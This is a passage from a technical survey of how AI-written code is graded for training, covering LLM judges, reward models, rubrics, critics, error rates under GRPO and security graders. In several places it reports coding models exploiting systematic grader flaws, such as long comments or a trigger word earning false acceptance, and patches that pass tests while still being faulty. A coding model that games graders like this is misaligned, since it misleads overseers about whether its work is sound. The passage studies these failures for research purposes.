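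Many judges' verdicts were affected by things that have no effect on whether a program works. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever answer came second. A developer can ask for a verdict in both orders and keep only those that agree, but this requires twice as many judgments and leaves fewer verdicts. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compares judges with programmers' own preferences. In it, o3-mini agreed with programmers on 66.3% of chat-based coding tasks, but on only 52.0% when its verdict also had to stay the same after the answers were swapped. Scoring each answer separately avoids the order problem, but when judges gave each answer a score from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied.

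Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. On average, twelve judges picked the correct program 79% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written both programs, but only 62% when Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were probably subtler. If so, a judge that is reliable enough at the start of training may become less so as the coding model improves.

These scores come from models released by mid-2025, and newer judges catch more. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, though the strictest rejected more than half of the correct ones. Contest problems and chip modules are easier to judge in one respect, because they are short and state their requirements in full, which a request about a large project rarely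 does.

### SWE-RM: predicting the test result

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model for work on whole repositories. It reads the complete record of a coding agent's attempt, including the commands, their output and the final patch (the proposed change to the code). It then answers YES or NO to the question of whether the attempt resolved the issue. The score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

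score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The reward model can therefore distinguish between two attempts that would both get a YES.

To make training data, the researchers ran Qwen3-Coder models and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks from public collections and recorded more than 400,000 attempts, of which about 100,000 were usable. They labelled each attempt by running the task's tests, then trained the reward model, SWE-RM, to predict the label. SWE-RM therefore learns to predict test results, and its labels include the tests' mistakes. The researchers removed tasks that no attempt had solved, which eliminates some impossible tests, and they expect a large and varied dataset to reduce much of the remaining noise. SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of attempts with a limit of 32,000 tokens, so they raised the limit to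 256,000.

SWE-RM is good at choosing among finished attempts. Taking the attempt it scored highest out of 32 at each problem raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

A grader that is good at selecting the best attempt may still work poorly as a training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models, A and B, that improved selection by almost the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points). In reinforcement learning, the coding model trained with A improved steadily, but the run with B became unstable and collapsed. Reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, including the failures, while selection only requires the best attempt to score highest.

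They therefore measured two more properties. One is ranking across all attempts, which they express as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Model A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. The other property is calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if about 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are successful, and likewise for other scores. To measure this, the researchers sorted attempts into ten bins by score and calculated

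calibration error = Σ (bin's share of attempts) × |success rate in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 attempts an average score of 0.9, but only 36 of them (60%) succeed. It gives the other 40 an average score of 0.2, and 8 of them (20%) succeed. The calibration error, which is the average gap between score and success rate weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. In training, the 24 failures in the high-scoring group would be rewarded almost as much as successes. Model A's calibration error was about a third of Model B's.

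The comparison does not show which property mattered more, because B was worse at both and the researchers had trained it on a different mix of data. Some calibration errors are harmless under GRPO. If a reward model scored every attempt 0.2 too high, subtracting the group's mean would remove the error. Errors that differ between attempts at the same task are the harmful ones, and they can also make the ranking wrong.

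The finished SWE-RM had a calibration error of about 0.05 and an AUC of just under 0.8 on the two Qwen3-Coder models, so it still misordered more than one in five pairs of correct and incorrect attempts. That AUC also pools attempts at all 500 problems, so a reward model can do fairly well by giving lower scores to attempts at hard problems. This does not help in GRPO, which only compares attempts at the same problem.

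### Agentic Rubrics: a checklist from the repository

A score from SWE-RM comes without an explanation. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, split the grading into two steps so that a developer can see where each point came from. First, an agent explores the repository as it was before the fix and writes a rubric. Its criteria cover whether the patch changes the right files and no others, whether it satisfies the issue, whether it leaves existing tests and dependencies alone, and whether it should behave properly when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). Then a judge that cannot access the repository reads the patch and marks every criterion as met or not:

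score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For the bill-splitting function, a rubric might require that the shares add up to the total (weight 3), that they differ by at most a cent (2), that the function keeps its name and arguments (2), and that the patch changes nothing else (1). The code that loses a cent fails only the first requirement and scores 5/8, or 0.63. The version that gives one person the whole remainder fails only the second and scores 6/8, or 0.75. A version that spreads the leftover cents scores 1. All three pass the original tests. The user didn't state the one-cent limit, but an agent might infer it from similar code elsewhere in the project.

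The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rubrics and GPT-5 to apply them, and chose the best of 16 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of problems the chosen attempts solved.

| How they chose the attempt | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
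| A judge reading only the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The benchmark's own tests (the ceiling) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics beat the plain judge by a modest margin with both coding models. They also cost less than agent-written tests, at about $0.29 per problem instead of $0.52. Part of the gain came from reading the repository. When the same model wrote rubrics from the issue alone, the result dropped by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder-30B. A model that has read the repository names the class and the method to add, where it might otherwise write only that the patch should target the code that handles certain operators.

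A precise criterion can also rule out a valid alternative. Human developers' own fixes averaged 0.82 on the rubrics, although all of them pass the tests, and they lost points most often on criteria about where to make the change. Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. In 54% of these cases, the failed criteria identified a real problem, such as an unhandled case or a bug whose cause was still there. In the other 46%, the criteria were mostly overly specific, redundant or mistaken. GPT-5 made these classifications, so the percentages reflect one model's opinion of another model's work.

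In one substantive case from Matplotlib, a charting library, saving a figure with a small inset chart crashed when the user asked for tight margins. A patch stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, and it passed every test. But the layout code ignored the inset as a result, so it no longer appeared in the right place. The rubric caught this because it required the inset to keep its size and position. The rubric also required the fix to set a particular attribute inside a particular method, which another good solution might not do.

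Gerek and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of error by instructing the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet. They applied the new rubrics to 7,291 patches from fifteen coding systems. In the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, a passing patch outscored a failing one from the same task about 83% of the time on average. This within-task comparison is more relevant to GRPO than a pooled AUC. The instruction only partly worked, because solutions resembling the original fix still scored higher than equally successful ones that did not. Some disagreements between rubric scores and test results came from tests that did not match the task. Others came from bad criteria, wrong verdicts, or the judge overlooking faults that stopped the code from running.

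A rubric score of 0.8 means that the patch meets an estimated 80% of the requirements by weight, not that it has an 80% chance of passing the tests. Another run of the agent may choose different requirements, so scores are comparable only between patches graded with the same rubric. These scores work for GRPO if every attempt at a task is graded with one rubric, but they don't support a fixed threshold across tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics only for selection and left training to later work. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a similar agent to write criteria for each issue, and rewards the coding model's intermediate steps for meeting them.

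### CTRL: rewarding criticism that leads to a repair

A critic is harder to train than a reward model because nobody has a list of correct criticisms to compare its output with. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure the quality of criticisms indirectly, using a method they call CTRL. The critic reads a program and writes a criticism, and a coding model revises the program in response. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes the tests and 0 otherwise.

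Training the critic on this reward from the start would be inefficient, because few of an untrained critic's comments lead to a successful repair. The researchers therefore first ran each program and gave the critic a hint based on the result, such as the exact error message. They fine-tuned the critic on the criticisms it wrote, but left out the hints so that it learned to write similar comments from the code alone. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using GRPO to compare several criticisms of each program. They kept the coding model unchanged throughout.

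Both the critic and the coding model were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2024, and the researchers tested them on CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems.

| Feedback before one revision | Problems solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test output | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
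| Critic after fine-tuning only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The last two columns are shares of all programs, so for the fully trained critic 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76. After fine-tuning, the critic fixed more wrong programs but also broke more correct ones, and the two effects cancelled out. After reinforcement learning, it fixed more wrong programs and broke fewer correct ones. The trained critic, which only read the code, did exactly as well as an untrained critic that was given the test results. After five rounds of criticism and revision, the coding model solved 16.24% of the problems.

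The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model, raising its score from 20.61% to 25.45% after five rounds. But the gains were small on easier problems, and on LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems, GPT-4o did slightly better with the untrained critic. Success still means passing the tests, so a comment earns the full reward even if it leads to a faulty program, as long as the tests are too thin to catch the fault. The reward also took little account of speed. On LiveCodeBench, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6% after revision with the trained critic.

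Learning to critique code can also make a model better at writing it. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixed ordinary programming tasks with tasks in which the model judged solutions and earned a reward for a correct judgement. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with programming tasks alone. Training only on critique tasks did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

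### Tests and reading together

Shum and colleagues tested the combination directly. In their reinforcement learning runs, an attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus its SWE-RM score, and one that failed earned only the score. An attempt that never finished earned the score minus 0.5. With this reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when the reward came from tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, it improved quickly at first but ended up behind the combination. The researchers also ran the trained models on other benchmarks, including these two:

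| Source of the reward | SWE-bench Live | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated reward model alone | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Three points on SWE-bench Verified is only 15 problems, but the combination also came first on all four other benchmarks tested. The poorly calibrated model was trained on only 5,000 examples, so calibration was probably not its only weakness.

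Combining tests with SWE-RM's scores helps most when every attempt at a task passes or every attempt fails. Tests alone then give GRPO no training signal, while SWE-RM's scores still separate the attempts. But what the coding model learns from that task then depends only on SWE-RM's scores, and GRPO magnifies any noise in them.

Tests, in turn, catch faults that a reading model overlooks. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) found that a judge approved some answers containing code that Python could not even parse. A syntax check would reject these answers and takes very little compute. The study also compared a model trained on test results with one trained on a judge's verdicts, giving each up to 128 attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Running the code showed a clear difference between the models throughout, but the judge scored them almost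 the same by 128 attempts.

Training can also combine the two methods, with a reading model judging the steps of an attempt and tests checking the result. Tests alone do not distinguish a wasteful route to a working patch from a direct one. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent propose several next steps at a time. A judge, which could also read the original fix, chose among them using a rubric that favoured useful habits, such as reproducing the bug first, and penalised careless errors and repetition. Finished attempts entered the training set only if they passed the tests. A model fine-tuned on 500 of these attempts did better on SWE-bench Verified than one fine-tuned on attempts selected by tests alone.

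Adding a reading model does little to correct for overly strict tests. In the reward that Shum and colleagues used, no failing attempt can outrank a passing one, whatever score the reading model gives it. If a test accepts only 334, 333 and 333, the function that returns 333, 333 and 334 still ranks below any that passes. Letting the reading model overrule the tests would fix this, but it would also let through faulty programs that look right. It is safer to use the reading model to check the tests before training begins, as Beam's agents do, and to repair or remove those that require something the user never asked for.

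## Missed faults and false alarms in correctness grading

Like tests, graders that read code sometimes accept faulty programs (false acceptances) and reject good ones (false rejections). For a developer who reads review comments, these are missed faults and false alarms. Both distort what the coding model learns in training, and which does more harm depends partly on how often the model's programs are correct.

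### What each error does to training

Suppose a grader pays a reward of 1 when it accepts a program and 0 when it rejects it. Let a be the share of faulty programs it accepts and b the share of correct programs it rejects. A faulty program then earns a on average, and a correct program earns 1 − b. The difference is

reward gap = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect grader has a gap of 1. The gap is 0.9 if both error rates are 5%, and 0 if both are 50%, when the grader does no better than a coin toss. If the gap is negative, faulty programs score higher on average than correct ones. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, the coding model can learn correctness only from the gap.

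Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this result for GRPO and tested it by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, halving the gap roughly doubles the training needed but doesn't change the final accuracy. But developers train for a limited number of steps, so slower learning often produces a weaker model.

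The formula describes random errors, which are equally likely whatever style a program is written in. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and found that such errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which leaves a gap of only 0.2, and a Qwen model scored 72.0, compared with 75.9 without the reversals. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the gap was larger, at 0.4. The formula is only a guide, because tolerance for noise also depends on the model and the training setup.

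When correct programs are rare, even a grader with low error rates can give much of its reward to faulty ones. Suppose a coding model writes 1,000 programs for a set of hard tasks and only 50 (5%) are correct. A grader that rejects 5% of correct programs and accepts 5% of faulty ones will accept, on average, 47.5 of the 50 correct programs and 47.5 of the 950 faulty ones. Half of the programs it rewards are therefore faulty, and so is half of the training set if a developer uses this grader to filter examples for fine-tuning.

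Reinforcement learning works better with the same grader because it also learns from the programs that receive no reward. Each correct program still has a 95% chance of a reward, and each faulty one has a 5% chance. If the false acceptances are random, each kind of fault goes unrewarded 19 times out of 20, so training makes it less common.

This is no longer true if the errors depend on style. Suppose 5% of faulty programs have long comments, and the grader accepts all of those and rejects the rest. The measured false-acceptance rate is still 5%, but a faulty program with long comments always earns 1, while a correct program earns 0.95 on average. As training teaches the coding model to write long comments, the false-acceptance rate climbs from 5% towards 100%. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment on arithmetic problems, in which the checker accepted wrong answers that contained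 a particular word. Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

False rejections can also affect a coding model's style. If a grader rejects correct programs because they lack safety checks nobody asked for, the model learns to add those checks everywhere.

A systematic error does this kind of damage only if the coding model can learn to trigger it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak tests with training on stricter ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Yet the two training methods' difference in accuracy on new problems stayed within a margin set in advance. The weak tests still separated correct programs from incorrect ones on average, and the coding model did not learn to exploit their gaps.

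### How often judges make each error

Earlier evidence suggested that models were poor judges of whether code is correct. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions matched their descriptions, then compared the verdicts with test results. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the faulty Java methods and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the faulty functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. It therefore rejected faulty code more often than correct code by only 22 percentage points in Java and 11 in Python. The smallest models did little better than chance.

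Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of false acceptances from all eight judges and attributed 27% to ambiguous descriptions. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was hallucination, in which a judge criticised statements that were not in the code or wrongly reported that a requirement was missing.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) studied how the prompt affects false rejections. They took more than 700 short Python tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct solution to each task with a buggy one. Five models judged every program under three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a fix if the verdict was no.

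The longer prompts usually made the judges stricter. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 73.2% when it also had to explain and fix. The share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and faulty programs therefore shrank from 0.71 to 0.27. In an earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), Jin and Chen suggest that asking a model for a fix biases it towards assuming that the code is faulty.

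Jin and Chen also classified the reasons the models gave for rejecting programs labelled correct. In 48.2% of cases, the reason given was an error in the program's logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1%, it was a requirement that wasn't in the task, much as CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. But this analysis relies on the labels, and many of the programs labelled correct were faulty.

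### A replication with corrected labels

Farrag found this in November 2026 while repeating the study with six current models. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reports the results and also cites the Verilog results mentioned earlier, which come from a separate study. The six reviewers were mostly the smaller, cheaper models in their families, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The repeat study used the original prompts and programs, plus Java translations of the HumanEval tasks.

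Farrag first audited the labels by running every program against the strongest public tests for its task. In the released MBPP data, the test code defined its checks but never called them, so any function that loaded passed. All 533 entries labeled correct passed, and so did 252 labeled buggy. Once Farrag called the checks, 507 entries labeled correct and none labeled buggy passed. The 533 entries also covered only 91 tasks, so one bad label could count against a reviewer several times. For example, eight MBPP programs labeled correct failed the stronger tests, and they accounted for 46 entries.

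Over half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. Twenty-eight of them differed from a working program only in their indentation. If a reviewer followed the instructions and accepted one of these programs, that counted as a false acceptance.

The audit left 1,036 programs, some of which were still mislabeled. Farrag checked the programs that reviewers had rejected against their written requirements, using the reviewers' counterexamples and other inputs. This check found 79 more programs that were labeled correct but had defects. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 5, the task's example gives 4, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The reference program also gave a wrong answer for 7.

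The table shows the share of programs labelled correct that reviewers rejected, and how it changed as the labels improved. Farrag calculated the first row from Jin and Chen's published results.

| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six current models, audited labels, with Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
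| Six current models, labels checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Faulty labels account for most of the false rejections recorded for the current models, and they probably inflated the original rates too. But they do not explain the difference between the first two rows, because both use the same labels and scoring. The newer models are probably better judges, although sampling settings and system prompts also changed between the studies.

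The prompt still had an effect, but a smaller one. On the audited labels, all six reviewers rejected correct programs more often when they had to explain and fix, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. On the final labels, the average increase was 2.2 points.

The true rate may be slightly higher than the last row shows, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected and could have missed some in accepted programs. The rate also depends on what counts as a fault. Some programs fail only at a numeric limit, for example when an integer becomes too large for Java to store. If these count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

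False acceptances were rare under both prompts, at 1.0% for a verdict alone and 0.8% with an explanation and fix. The corresponding gaps are 0.95 and 0.93, so the choice of prompt would hardly matter for training on programs like these. However, these programs are short, self-contained functions with written requirements, while Crupi and colleagues used functions that often depended on other code. The improvement from 0.22 to 0.95 is therefore partly due to easier programs.

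The richer prompt produces explanations and fixes that a developer can check. When a reviewer correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time, and 85.1% on the two benchmarks with the strongest tests. Judge models rated 99.5% of the explanations as identifying the right defect. In one case, Claude Haiku rejected a function for the greatest common divisor, traced it on the inputs 35 and 21, and showed that it would keep calling itself with the same two numbers.

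Fixes to correct programs were riskier. After Farrag removed the programs that turned out to be defective, 28.9% of the fixes broke the program or did not run, although the sample was only 121 fixes.

Farrag also tested whether execution results would help. Reviewers saw the examples from the written requirement and what the program returned for each. On the audited labels, this lowered false rejections by 1.5 points and false acceptances by 0.5. On the final labels, false rejections fell by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. Results on a few printed examples probably add little when a model can work out the same examples by reading.

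Letting an agent run code did not prevent false rejections either. OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-6.2 Astra, accepted none of 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of 143 programs labelled correct, some of which may have been defective. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own fixed version, not the submitted program. A successful run of the fixed version does not show that the original was faulty.

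### Errors that depend on wording and appearance

There is evidence that many grading errors are systematic, which average error rates do not show. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had two small Qwen models and a GPT model judge pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench, and changed only the notes that accompanied the programs. Verdicts shifted systematically with wording and other surface features, and the shifts were usually larger on harder problems. A cue raised a judge's measured accuracy when it favoured the correct program and lowered it when it favoured the faulty one, so a high accuracy score can hide this kind of error.

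Crupi and colleagues took programs that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what the programs did, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java programs and 36% of the Python ones, so its original verdicts had depended partly on how the code was written.

They also report that judges overrate code written by models and underrate code written by people. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because all the human-written functions passed their tests, so a judge could only underrate them. Still, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the correct human-written Java methods, compared with 28% of all correct Java methods. In training, this preference might steer a coding model away from writing code the way people do.

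### Whether a training grader can afford false alarms

A reviewer that comments on developers' code has to consider the reader's time. Trębacz and colleagues want OpenAI's reviewer to make a comment only when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug now saves 60 minutes of later work, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 65% chance of being correct saves an average of 39 − 10 − 7 = 22 minutes. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. The break-even point is 37.5%. A comment about a typo that would take only 5 minutes to deal with later isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct.

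The chance that a reported bug is real depends on how common bugs are. With Farrag's final error rates for the explain-and-fix prompt, 34.7% of rejections would be of correct code if 10 of 100 programs were buggy, and 12.1% if 30 were. When most code is correct, even a small false-rejection rate produces many false alarms. OpenAI accepts that its reviewer will miss some bugs in order to limit false alarms, since developers would ignore a tool that was often wrong.

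According to Trębacz and colleagues, the priorities can be reversed for a training grader because nobody has to read its false alarms. They say it should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes it over-sensitive.

The reward gap alone does not support this, because 1 − a − b gives both errors the same weight. A stricter grader widens the gap only if its false acceptances fall by more than its false rejections rise. The explain-and-fix prompt does not meet this condition in either study, falling slightly short with Farrag's reviewers and far short with GPT-4o.

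GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, however, and this makes the errors unequal. As Rad and colleagues show, the difference in average advantage between correct and faulty programs is

advantage gap = (1 − a − b) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all attempts that the grader accepts. When success is rare, false acceptances raise q and with it the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantage gap. When success is common, false rejections have this effect. The table applies the formula to two graders with the same reward gap of 0.9, assuming large groups.

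| Share of attempts that are correct | Perfect grader | 10% false acceptances only | 10% false rejections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

Each row compares graders at one success rate. On hard tasks, where few attempts are correct, the over-sensitive grader does much less damage, as OpenAI's argument requires, but on easy tasks it does more. An experiment by Rad and colleagues, reported by Gupta and Joshi, is consistent with the hard-task result. With a reward gap of 0.3, the coding model scored 16.0 when most grading errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. The difference is small but in the predicted direction.

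OpenAI's claim has stronger support when the grader filters examples for fine-tuning. In the case with 50 correct programs out of 1,000, reducing false acceptances from 5% to 1% lowers the faulty share of the accepted programs from 50% to 17%, while eliminating false rejections lowers it only to 49%. A grader that accepted only 1% of the faulty programs would leave a training set that was 19% faulty even if it rejected 20% of the correct ones.

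False rejections do more harm if they fall mainly on hard tasks, where correct attempts are scarce. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. Suppose 5% of attempts at a task are correct and GRPO compares eight at a time. A grader that makes no errors rewards at least one attempt in 34% of groups. For a grader whose only error is to reject 49% of correct attempts, this falls to 19%, and the coding model learns nothing from the other groups.

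The claim is weakest when over-sensitivity follows a pattern. If the grader repeatedly applies the same made-up requirement, the coding model can raise its reward by meeting it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained too hard to score well with its grader may produce overly cautious or stylised code, which is partly why they treat the reviewer for developers as a separate training task.

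Random false alarms from a training grader are therefore tolerable on hard tasks, but the same strictness becomes harmful as the coding model improves and most of its attempts are correct. The grader's error rates can also change during training, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately, on the coding model's own output, at the start and end of training.

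## Security: grading what an attacker could make the code do

A program is secure if it keeps within its limits even when somebody chooses the input in order to break them. Suppose a web service lets users download files from one folder, `/safedir`, and the coding model writes:

```python
import os

def read_file(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join("/safedir", name))
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
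        raise PermissionError(name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The function joins the requested name to the folder and works out where the result points, following any `..`, which means "go up one folder". It then checks that this location starts with `/safedir`. It passes two tests, returning `notes.txt` and rejecting `../etc/passwd`, which points to `/etc/passwd`. But if the server also has a folder called `/safedir-private`, a user can request `../safedir-private/keys.txt`. That points to `/safedir-private/keys.txt`, which also starts with `/safedir`, so the function returns the keys. Checking for `/safedir/`, with a slash at the end, fixes this.

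This is also a correctness fault, because the task was to read from one folder only. It matters for security because an attacker may choose the input. An ordinary user would never type that name, so the fault could stay in the code for years without causing harm, but an attacker will look for such a name and needs only one. Requests also tend to leave security out. For example, a user who asks for a download function may not say which files it must refuse.

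A program can therefore do well on functional tests and badly on security tests. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 changes to real Python projects with separate tests for function and security. A coding agent running on GPT-5.4 met the functional standard on 93.0% of the tasks and the security standard on 28.5%.

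### What each kind of grader can see

Many static analysers follow data through a program. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built one that marks where untrusted input enters the code and where it could do harm, such as in a database query. The analyser reports a vulnerability if the input can reach a harmful point without passing through a safeguard. In `read_file`, the input is `name` and the harm could come from `open`. The analyser accepts both the faulty function and the repaired one if its rules count any check on the start of a path as a safeguard, and flags both if they count none. It would need a rule about the missing slash to tell them apart. An analyser does, however, cover routes through the code that no test exercises.

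A judge doesn't need such a rule. It may find the missing slash by reasoning about what paths look like, but it has to predict what the program would do with hostile input, and it can report vulnerabilities that don't exist. A vulnerability reward model is trained on functions that people have labelled as vulnerable or safe, so it probably works best on flaws similar to those examples.

The remaining option is to run an attack. If a request for `../safedir-private/keys.txt` returns the keys, that shows the function is vulnerable without relying on the grader's opinion. But if every attack fails, the function may still be vulnerable to one that nobody tried.

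Le and colleagues compared several graders on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-critical tasks in five languages, using test inputs whose correct verdicts they knew. The last column of the table gives the reward gap, here the share of insecure cases a grader caught minus the share of secure cases it flagged.

| Grader | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases flagged | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
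| CodeQL, a static analyser | 33.6% | 18.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reading the code | 73.1% | 37.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2, reading a record of the run | 99.8% | 23.9% | 0.76 |
| Fixed rules, applied to a record of the run | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.95 |

The comparison favours the graders that saw a run, because they received the result of an input that would expose any fault, while the others had to work from the code. The last two rows therefore measure how well a grader recognises a successful attack, which is often easier than finding one.

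Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a reward model to judge whether a function is vulnerable. They first had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning about functions with known labels and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the results. They then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to reward correct verdicts. The model's input includes the type of weakness to look for, taken from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. On average across four benchmarks, it caught 81.2% of vulnerable functions, and 59.4% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

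Wu and colleagues combine these two figures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, and report an average of 67.9 for their model, 66.3 for GPT-4.1 and 65.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a grader that flags every function would score 66.7 on a benchmark where half of the functions are vulnerable, because it would catch every vulnerable one and half of its flags would be correct. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) makes a similar criticism of benchmarks that pair vulnerable and safe code.

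One such benchmark is PrimeVul, which pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions. The reward model caught 80.7% of the vulnerable functions, and 50.3% of its flags were correct. If there were equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, it also flagged about 80% of the safe ones. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), language models rarely judge both functions in a PrimeVul pair correctly. The models in that study made almost no mistakes about the local structure of the code, so their errors came from judging whether it was dangerous.

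The models may already contain some of the missing information. *Reva* (2026) reads a vulnerability score from a language model's internal representations instead of asking the model for a verdict. On PrimeVul, this method matched or beat agents running on the same model, produced fewer false positives, and took about one second per function. That speed would suit reinforcement learning, which requires scoring thousands of programs.

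### How well agents find real flaws

Agents that search whole projects have a much better record. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) collected published evidence on real software and calculated how many of each system's reported vulnerabilities were real.

| System | Date | Findings confirmed as real |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW, a commercial agent | June 2025 | 72% of 886 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model | May 2026 | 90.6% of 1,752 |
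| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | around May 2026 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with a published set of tools | October 2026 | 94.5% |

About one in ten of the assessed findings from Mythos Preview was therefore a false alarm. The false-positive rate in the CWEval table is a different measure. It is the share of secure code that a grader flags, and it can be far lower when most of the code is sound.

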